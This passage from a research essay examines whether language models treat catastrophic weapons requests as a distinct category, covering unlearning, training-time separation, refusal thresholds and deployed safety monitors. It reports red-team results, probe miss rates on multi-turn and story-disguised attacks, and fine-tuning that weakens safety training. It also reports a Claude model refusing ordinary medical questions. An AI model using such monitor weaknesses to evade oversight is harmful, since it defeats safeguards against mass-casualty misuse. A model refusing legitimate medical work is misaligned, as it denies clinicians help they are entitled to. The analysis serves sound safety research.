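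The result fits the idea that a model stores facts and produces abuse in different ways, but it doesn't prove it, because the two objectives differ in too many respects. One acts at a single layer with a random target, and the other acts at nine layers with a learned target. Acting at more layers might also help with hazardous knowledge. The knowledge objective is also unreliable. On Llama its combined score was 0.00, which the metric gives when a model's general accuracy has fallen to chance. Standard RMU scored no better than the untouched model on Llama and Qwen, and barely better on OLMo, so the clear results from Zephyr may not carry over to other models.

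Even a firm difference between knowledge and toxicity would be little evidence about how models represent catastrophic harm, because a protocol for growing a pathogen and a guide to forging cheques are both knowledge. A more informative comparison would use the same objective to remove each kind of knowledge, then check whether the same settings work for both and whether removing one affects the other.

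Atil and colleagues also draw on earlier research which found that chat training shifted refusal directions considerably but left facts stored in largely the same places. This agrees with Weng and colleagues' finding that chat training changed refusal more than the recognition of harm.

### Creating a separate location during training

If ordinary pretraining mixes hazardous facts with harmless ones, a developer can try to keep them apart from the beginning. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed a way of doing this in *Gradient Routing*. For each training document, the developer chooses which weights may learn from it:

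change in *W* = −η·*M*·∂*L*/∂*W*

In this formula, η is the learning rate, and *M* is 1 for weights that the document can update and 0 for the rest. If documents about virology update only one block of weights, that block should come to store the model's knowledge of virology, and deleting the block should remove that knowledge.

The method works even when the developer labels only some of the relevant documents. A plausible reason is that the block soon becomes good at predicting virology text, including in unlabeled documents. Those documents then produce only small errors, so the other weights have little left to learn from them.

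Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a refinement called selective gradient masking in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a small model on English Wikipedia, let biology articles update only a dedicated set of parameters, and then removed those parameters. An attacker needed seven times as many fine-tuning steps to restore the biology knowledge as they did after the unlearning method RMU. When some articles were mislabeled, masking also balanced forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge better than leaving articles labeled as biology out of the training data.

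These experiments show that training can force a language model to store its knowledge of a subject in a separate block. They don't suggest that models do this without such training. The block's contents also depend on the labels, so labelling documents as biology produces a block that stores biology. A developer could create a block for catastrophic knowledge by sending it documents about pathogens, nerve agents and nuclear devices, and sending harmless science elsewhere. Researchers could then test whether the block also becomes active when the model reads a request for such a weapon, which would connect the storage of facts with the recognition of danger.

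A simpler approach is to leave hazardous documents out of pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out text about biological threats and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models protected after pretraining. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

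Models trained on filtered data never had most of the hazardous material, and they relearn it slowly. Models that have undergone unlearning regain it much faster, which is a strong sign that unlearning did not remove the knowledge.

The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, so a model can understand such material without having stored it. Recognising a dangerous request may not require stored hazardous information either. Comparing the harm signals of a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered model on the same pathogen requests would test this directly. If the signals matched, the filtered model's harm signal would depend on general knowledge of disease and weapons, not on the specific facts that make the request dangerous to answer.

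## What safety training could do with a separate category

Developers already treat catastrophic harm separately in their written rules. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, mostly explains how a model should weigh competing considerations, but it sets firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases, including help with mass-casualty weapons. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, lists biological and nuclear weapons among the harms they should never facilitate.

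A model can obey such a rule without representing the category that the rule names, for example by using a separate signal for each type of weapon.

In *Beyond Static Alignment*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a rule of this kind into the weights of Qwen3-8B. Their system, PACT, has a fixed list of "immutable" risks and a second list that a company using the model can adjust. The model first writes down whether a request falls under the fixed list. If it does, the model must refuse or steer the user towards something safer, and the company's settings don't apply.

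The fixed list includes biological, chemical and nuclear threats, but also financial fraud, money laundering and the abuse of people's private information. Each risk has its own label, so this training rewards a model for telling the subjects apart and then treating them alike. It does not require the model to have a signal that distinguishes weapons requests as a group from fraud.

The model also didn't always follow the rule. When a request triggered the fixed list, 83% of replies were safe on one benchmark and 99% on another. When Si and colleagues removed the written classification step, the model's score for following a company's settings fell from 0.557 to 0.234, on a scale from −1 to 1. Much of the control therefore came from the model writing out the category before it replied. This may be the easiest way for a developer to add a category, and it doesn't require a dedicated direction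 in the activations.

### When a refusal is worth its cost

The most obvious use of a category is a stricter threshold for refusing. Let *p* be the probability that a request is dangerous, *L*ₕ the loss if the model answers a dangerous request, and *L*ᵣ the loss if it refuses a harmless one. Answering has an expected loss of *p*·*L*ₕ, and refusing has one of (1 − *p*)·*L*ᵣ. Refusal is therefore worthwhile when

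*p* > *L*ᵣ / (*L*ᵣ + *L*ₕ)

If the harm from a scam is 10 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If the harm from a pathogen is 100,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.001%. A model should then answer a question about scams that has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and refuse one about pathogens that has a 0.01% chance. (*L*ₕ should include only the harm that the answer adds. If the user could easily find the same information in a library, *L*ₕ is small however terrible the outcome.)

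These thresholds differ by a factor of nearly 10,000, which looks like a strong case for a category. But a good graded estimate of severity can supply both of them. Rearranging the rule and taking logarithms gives

refuse when log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + log₁₀(*L*ₕ / *L*ᵣ) > 0

The first term depends only on how likely the danger is, and the second only on how severe it is. The second term is 1 for the scam, 5 for the pathogen, and somewhere in between for harms of intermediate severity. A model with one direction for likelihood and another for severity could apply the rule by adding the two values.

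The graded rule also works against cover stories. Suppose a user claims to be a vaccine researcher, and the claim lowers the chance of danger from 1% to 0.01%. That is still ten times the threshold for the pathogen, so the model should refuse.

The rule depends on the severity estimate. If the model underestimates the pathogen's harm and treats it as only 1,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold rises to 0.1%. The model would then answer a request with a 0.05% chance of being dangerous, even though the true expected harm is 50 times the loss from a wrong refusal. Such errors are plausible because some models rate large losses as hardly worse than small ones. With a separate category, the model would apply the strict threshold to every request in the category, regardless of how severe it judged the harm to be.

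A separate category would also make it easier to change how the model responds to one kind of request without affecting others. Suppose a developer wants the model to be ten times stricter about pathogens and increases the weight on the severity term by 20%. For the pathogen request, the term rises from 5 to 6, which lowers the refusal threshold to 0.0001%. For the scam request, it rises from 1 to 1.2, which lowers the threshold from 9% to about 6%, so the model refuses more harmless questions about scams. With a separate signal for catastrophe, the developer could add 1 to the pathogen request's total without changing the scam request's.

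A severity scale that rises steeply near the top would have almost the same effect, so this advantage is not unique to a separate category. Unlike any severity scale, a separate signal could keep working when something weakens the model's sense of severity, and it could follow a boundary that severity doesn't predict, such as a rule against helping with ricin even when there is only one intended victim. A set of subject signals would follow such a boundary equally well.

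### Rare dangers among millions of requests

Very few requests to a popular chatbot are attempts to build a weapon, which limits what any monitor can achieve. Suppose ten million requests include 100 dangerous ones, and a monitor catches 90% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags

0.9 × 100 = 90 dangerous requests

0.01 × 9,999,900 = 99,999 harmless requests

Only about 90 of the roughly 100,000 flags are correct, or 0.09%. At that rate, refusing the flagged requests does less damage than answering them only if the harm is more than about 1,100 times as bad as a wrong refusal. For harms 10 times as bad, the model should answer, because 0.09% is far below the 9% threshold for refusing. For harms 100,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.001%, so the model should refuse even though more than 99.9% of the flags are wrong.

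In this example, dangerous requests make up 0.001% of all traffic, about the same as the threshold for the pathogen, so a model following the rule would be close to refusing a request it knew nothing about. A threshold that low is usable only if the model can estimate tiny probabilities accurately, and a developer would need millions of labelled requests to check that it can.

A system can send flagged requests to a stricter review instead of refusing them. A second check does far less harm than a wrong refusal, so it is worthwhile at a much lower probability of danger. This use does not need a separate category either, because signals for subjects are enough for the first step. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's systems start with a low-compute filter that detects high-risk topics and run a more compute-intensive classifier only on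 what the filter flags.

### Monitors in use

Anthropic's system for weapons requests, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, also has two stages. A linear probe reads the activations of every layer while Claude writes its reply. If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is

0.55 × (probe score) + 0.45 × (classifier score)

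In December 2025, the group ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The table applies these rates to the ten million requests above. Its last column assumes each stage catches 90 of the 100 dangerous requests, because nobody knows how many real requests were dangerous.

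| | Share of traffic | Requests | Dangerous, if 90 are caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor in the example | 1% | 100,089 | 0.09% |
| Anthropic's probe alone | 5.5% | 550,000 | 0.02% |
| Anthropic's full system | 0.05% | 5,000 | 1.8% |

With the full system, refusing would break even if the harm prevented were about 55 times as bad as a wrong refusal. The second look lowers that ratio from 1,100.

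Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the result of an earlier design. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that its classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 Claude conversations, or about 19 conversations. The comparison overstates the improvement, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073% of production traffic.

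To test for missed cases, the group paid people to attack the system. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons. Testing of a previous version found five such attacks in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7, so finding only one is little evidence that the system improved. Successful attacks were rare in both versions. Experts outside the paid programme broke the previous version completely, using considerable effort and automated tools.

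A linear probe adds up weighted evidence, so it can detect nerve agents through one set of signals and pathogens through another. Its success therefore does not show that Claude has a category for weapons of mass destruction.

The probes detect more than the surface of the text. He et al. applied their probes for weapons requests to models fine-tuned to communicate in a cipher. Probes trained on the original models still detected harmful requests, with an AUROC of about 0.99.

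Google has deployed similar probes for a different danger. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied requests for help with cyberattacks, most of which would count as ordinary harm. The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to do the same job at more than 10,000 times the cost.

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
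|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security requests that resemble attacks | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe raised almost ten times as many false alarms on harmless security requests as on ordinary prompts, so it is probably detecting partly the subject. It also missed a large share of disguised attacks. Combining the probe with Gemini worked better than using either alone. The combined system used the probe's result when its score was extreme and sent the uncertain 8% of requests to Gemini.

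To set the probe's threshold, Kramár and colleagues had to decide how to weigh the two kinds of error. They gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts a weight of 50 and the rate of missed attacks a weight of 5. This seems to treat a false alarm as ten times as bad as a missed attack, but the weights apply to rates, and harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. With *N*ₕ harmless requests and *N*ₐ attacks, the weights imply

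(*N*ₕ · *L*ᵣ) / (*N*ₐ · *L*ₕ) = 50 / 5

If there are 100,000 harmless requests for every attack, as in the earlier example, *L*ₕ is 10,000 times *L*ᵣ. A developer who uses the same weights for fraud and pathogens treats them as equally harmful, unless pathogen requests are correspondingly rarer.

### General and category-specific training

If a model handles catastrophic requests separately, training on those requests alone should strengthen its response to them without changing its other responses. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) come closest to testing this in *When Do Model Internals Help?*. They used preference optimisation to train chat models on pairs of safe and unsafe replies, covering either harm in general or one of three categories: cybercrime, physical harm or toxicity. They then attacked each model with prompts that discourage refusal. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

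| Requests | Model | No extra training | General training | Training on the same category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 25% | 42% |
| Cybercrime | Qwen2.5-14B | 37% | 26% | 38% |
| Physical harm | Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 15% | 16% |
| Physical harm | Qwen2.5-14B | 36% | 28% | 25% |
| Toxicity | Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 4% | 3% |
| Toxicity | Qwen2.5-14B | 16% | 8% | 9% |

General training was much better for cybercrime and about as good for the rest. The gaps for physical harm and toxicity were fewer than two of the 75 test prompts. The cybercrime comparison is less fair, because that category had only 787 training pairs, while the others had 1,500 each. However, training Llama on physical harm also lowered the success of cybercrime attacks to 25%, so the kind of training data may matter more than the amount.

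That last result is a problem for a developer who wants to change how a model responds to only one category. Training on physical harm also changed how Llama handled cybercrime and toxicity, which would be expected if the model refuses all three through largely the same mechanism. Category-specific training had no clear advantage with steering methods either. In Llama, the most effective steering method left 28% of physical-harm attacks successful with either kind of training.

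None of this tests catastrophic requests separately. The physical-harm prompts mix some about chemical and biological weapons with others about ordinary violence. The training pairs for that category cover violence, human trafficking and cruelty to animals. Narrow training might work better for weapons requests, which differ more from ordinary crime in subject and vocabulary.

Stronger safety training can also make a model refuse more harmless requests, though it doesn't always. When Guan and colleagues trained on a larger general set of 5,406 pairs, the smallest Qwen model's refusal rate on harmless prompts that sound dangerous rose from 48% to 69%. The rate rose from 3% to 5% in the 14-billion-parameter model and fell from 11% to 9% in Llama.

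More selective training seems possible within a single subject. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trained two models to refuse the hazardous biology questions in WMDP, then tested them on ordinary virology questions from a general exam. Inside the models, 43% of the virology questions fell in the region that contained 90% of the hazardous ones. Ordinary refusal training put the boundary between answering and refusing through this overlap, and where the virology questions most resembled hazardous ones, the models refused both kinds up to 100% of the time.

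A different method trained the models to predict the answer and to refuse at the same time, and this moved the boundary to the edge of the hazardous group. Refusals of hazardous questions still reached 100%, but refusals of the virology questions nearest to them rose only to about a third. The models could therefore learn to treat two kinds of biology differently, which would not be possible with a signal for biology alone. But the two sets of questions come from different exams, so the models may have learned a difference in style.

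### False alarms

A probe can flag a harmless request because it contains alarming words. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained general harm probes on four base models and tested them on prompts from other sources. The probes flagged 59% to 81% of toxic prompts and at most 3% of everyday instructions, but they also flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sound harmful. If one request in a hundred were a benign prompt of this kind, ten million requests would include 100,000 of them, and such a probe would flag about 29,000 to 42,000 of those.

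Tsatsos used only 450 training prompts, and a weapons monitor with more data should do better. But changing the threshold would not have been an easy fix, because a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in the original collection caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the new one. Guan and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. They set thresholds to give a 5% false alarm rate on a small calibration set, but two of their probes gave rates of 12% and 19% on new text. Errors of this size matter a great deal for a rule that depends on the difference between 0.001% and 0.1%.

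False alarms would mostly affect people who work in biology and medicine. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model released in June 2026, refused ordinary medical questions, including ones about textbook anatomy and ones that asked it to diagnose inherited metabolic diseases from a list of symptoms. Anthropic says its biology and chemistry classifier targets content that could help malicious users, which these questions do not resemble. Outside testers can't tell whether that classifier, the model's own training or something else caused the refusals.

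If the model or the classifier reacts to biology in general, as some features in small models seem to, treating "weapons" requests more strictly will also mean treating medical requests more strictly. A wrong refusal also does more harm to a doctor with a sick patient than to someone idly curious. If it does ten times as much harm, the threshold for refusing a pathogen request should rise from 0.001% to 0.01%.

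*RefusalBench* (2026) shows what a definition that goes beyond the subject might look like. A biology prompt counts as one that a model should refuse only if it meets five conditions:

- it comes from a high-risk source record
- it explicitly aims to improve a harmful property
- it asks for a procedure or something else the user could act on
- it has no defensive, diagnostic or therapeutic purpose
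- it is specific enough for independent reviewers to agree that refusal is right

Training on such prompts could teach a model to respond to the purpose of a request. But the benchmark's versions come from their own family of templates, so training would also need harmless prompts built from the same templates.

### Missed cases and reliance on one signal

A strict rule for a named category doesn't protect against dangers outside it. Suppose a request could lead to an industrial disaster as bad as the pathogen, but the category covers only biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the model applies its ordinary threshold of 9%, it will answer when the chance of danger is 1%, even though the expected harm is 1,000 times the loss from a wrong refusal. With an accurate severity estimate, the model would refuse. A developer could use both the category rule and the severity estimate,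 and apply whichever threshold is stricter.

The boundary of the category is partly a choice. Gupta and colleagues say other studies may define these weapons differently, as long as they do so clearly beforehand. Models don't seem to share a boundary based on biology alone. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models on requests about biological risks and lists the prompts that every model refused. At the strictest setting, the list has four prompts: two about analysing targets and their vulnerabilities, one about getting round official controls and one about the details of a facility. None is mainly about the science of pathogens, and together they look more like attack planning.

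A dedicated signal could also become a single point of failure. Guan and colleagues found that later training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. Training three models on 20,000 everyday instructions raised the average success rate of one kind of attack from 3% to 44%. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, blocking replies flagged by a separate probe cut the average success rate of two kinds of attack from 50% to 4%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. The probe read the activations of a larger model that processed the same text, so the later training had not affected it.

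Extra monitors help most when they miss different requests. Two monitors that each miss 10% of dangerous requests will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they always miss the same requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their probe and an external classifier overlapped less than those of two external classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked best. Two monitors that relied on the same signal for catastrophe would lose much of that benefit, because any request that failed to trigger the signal would get past both.
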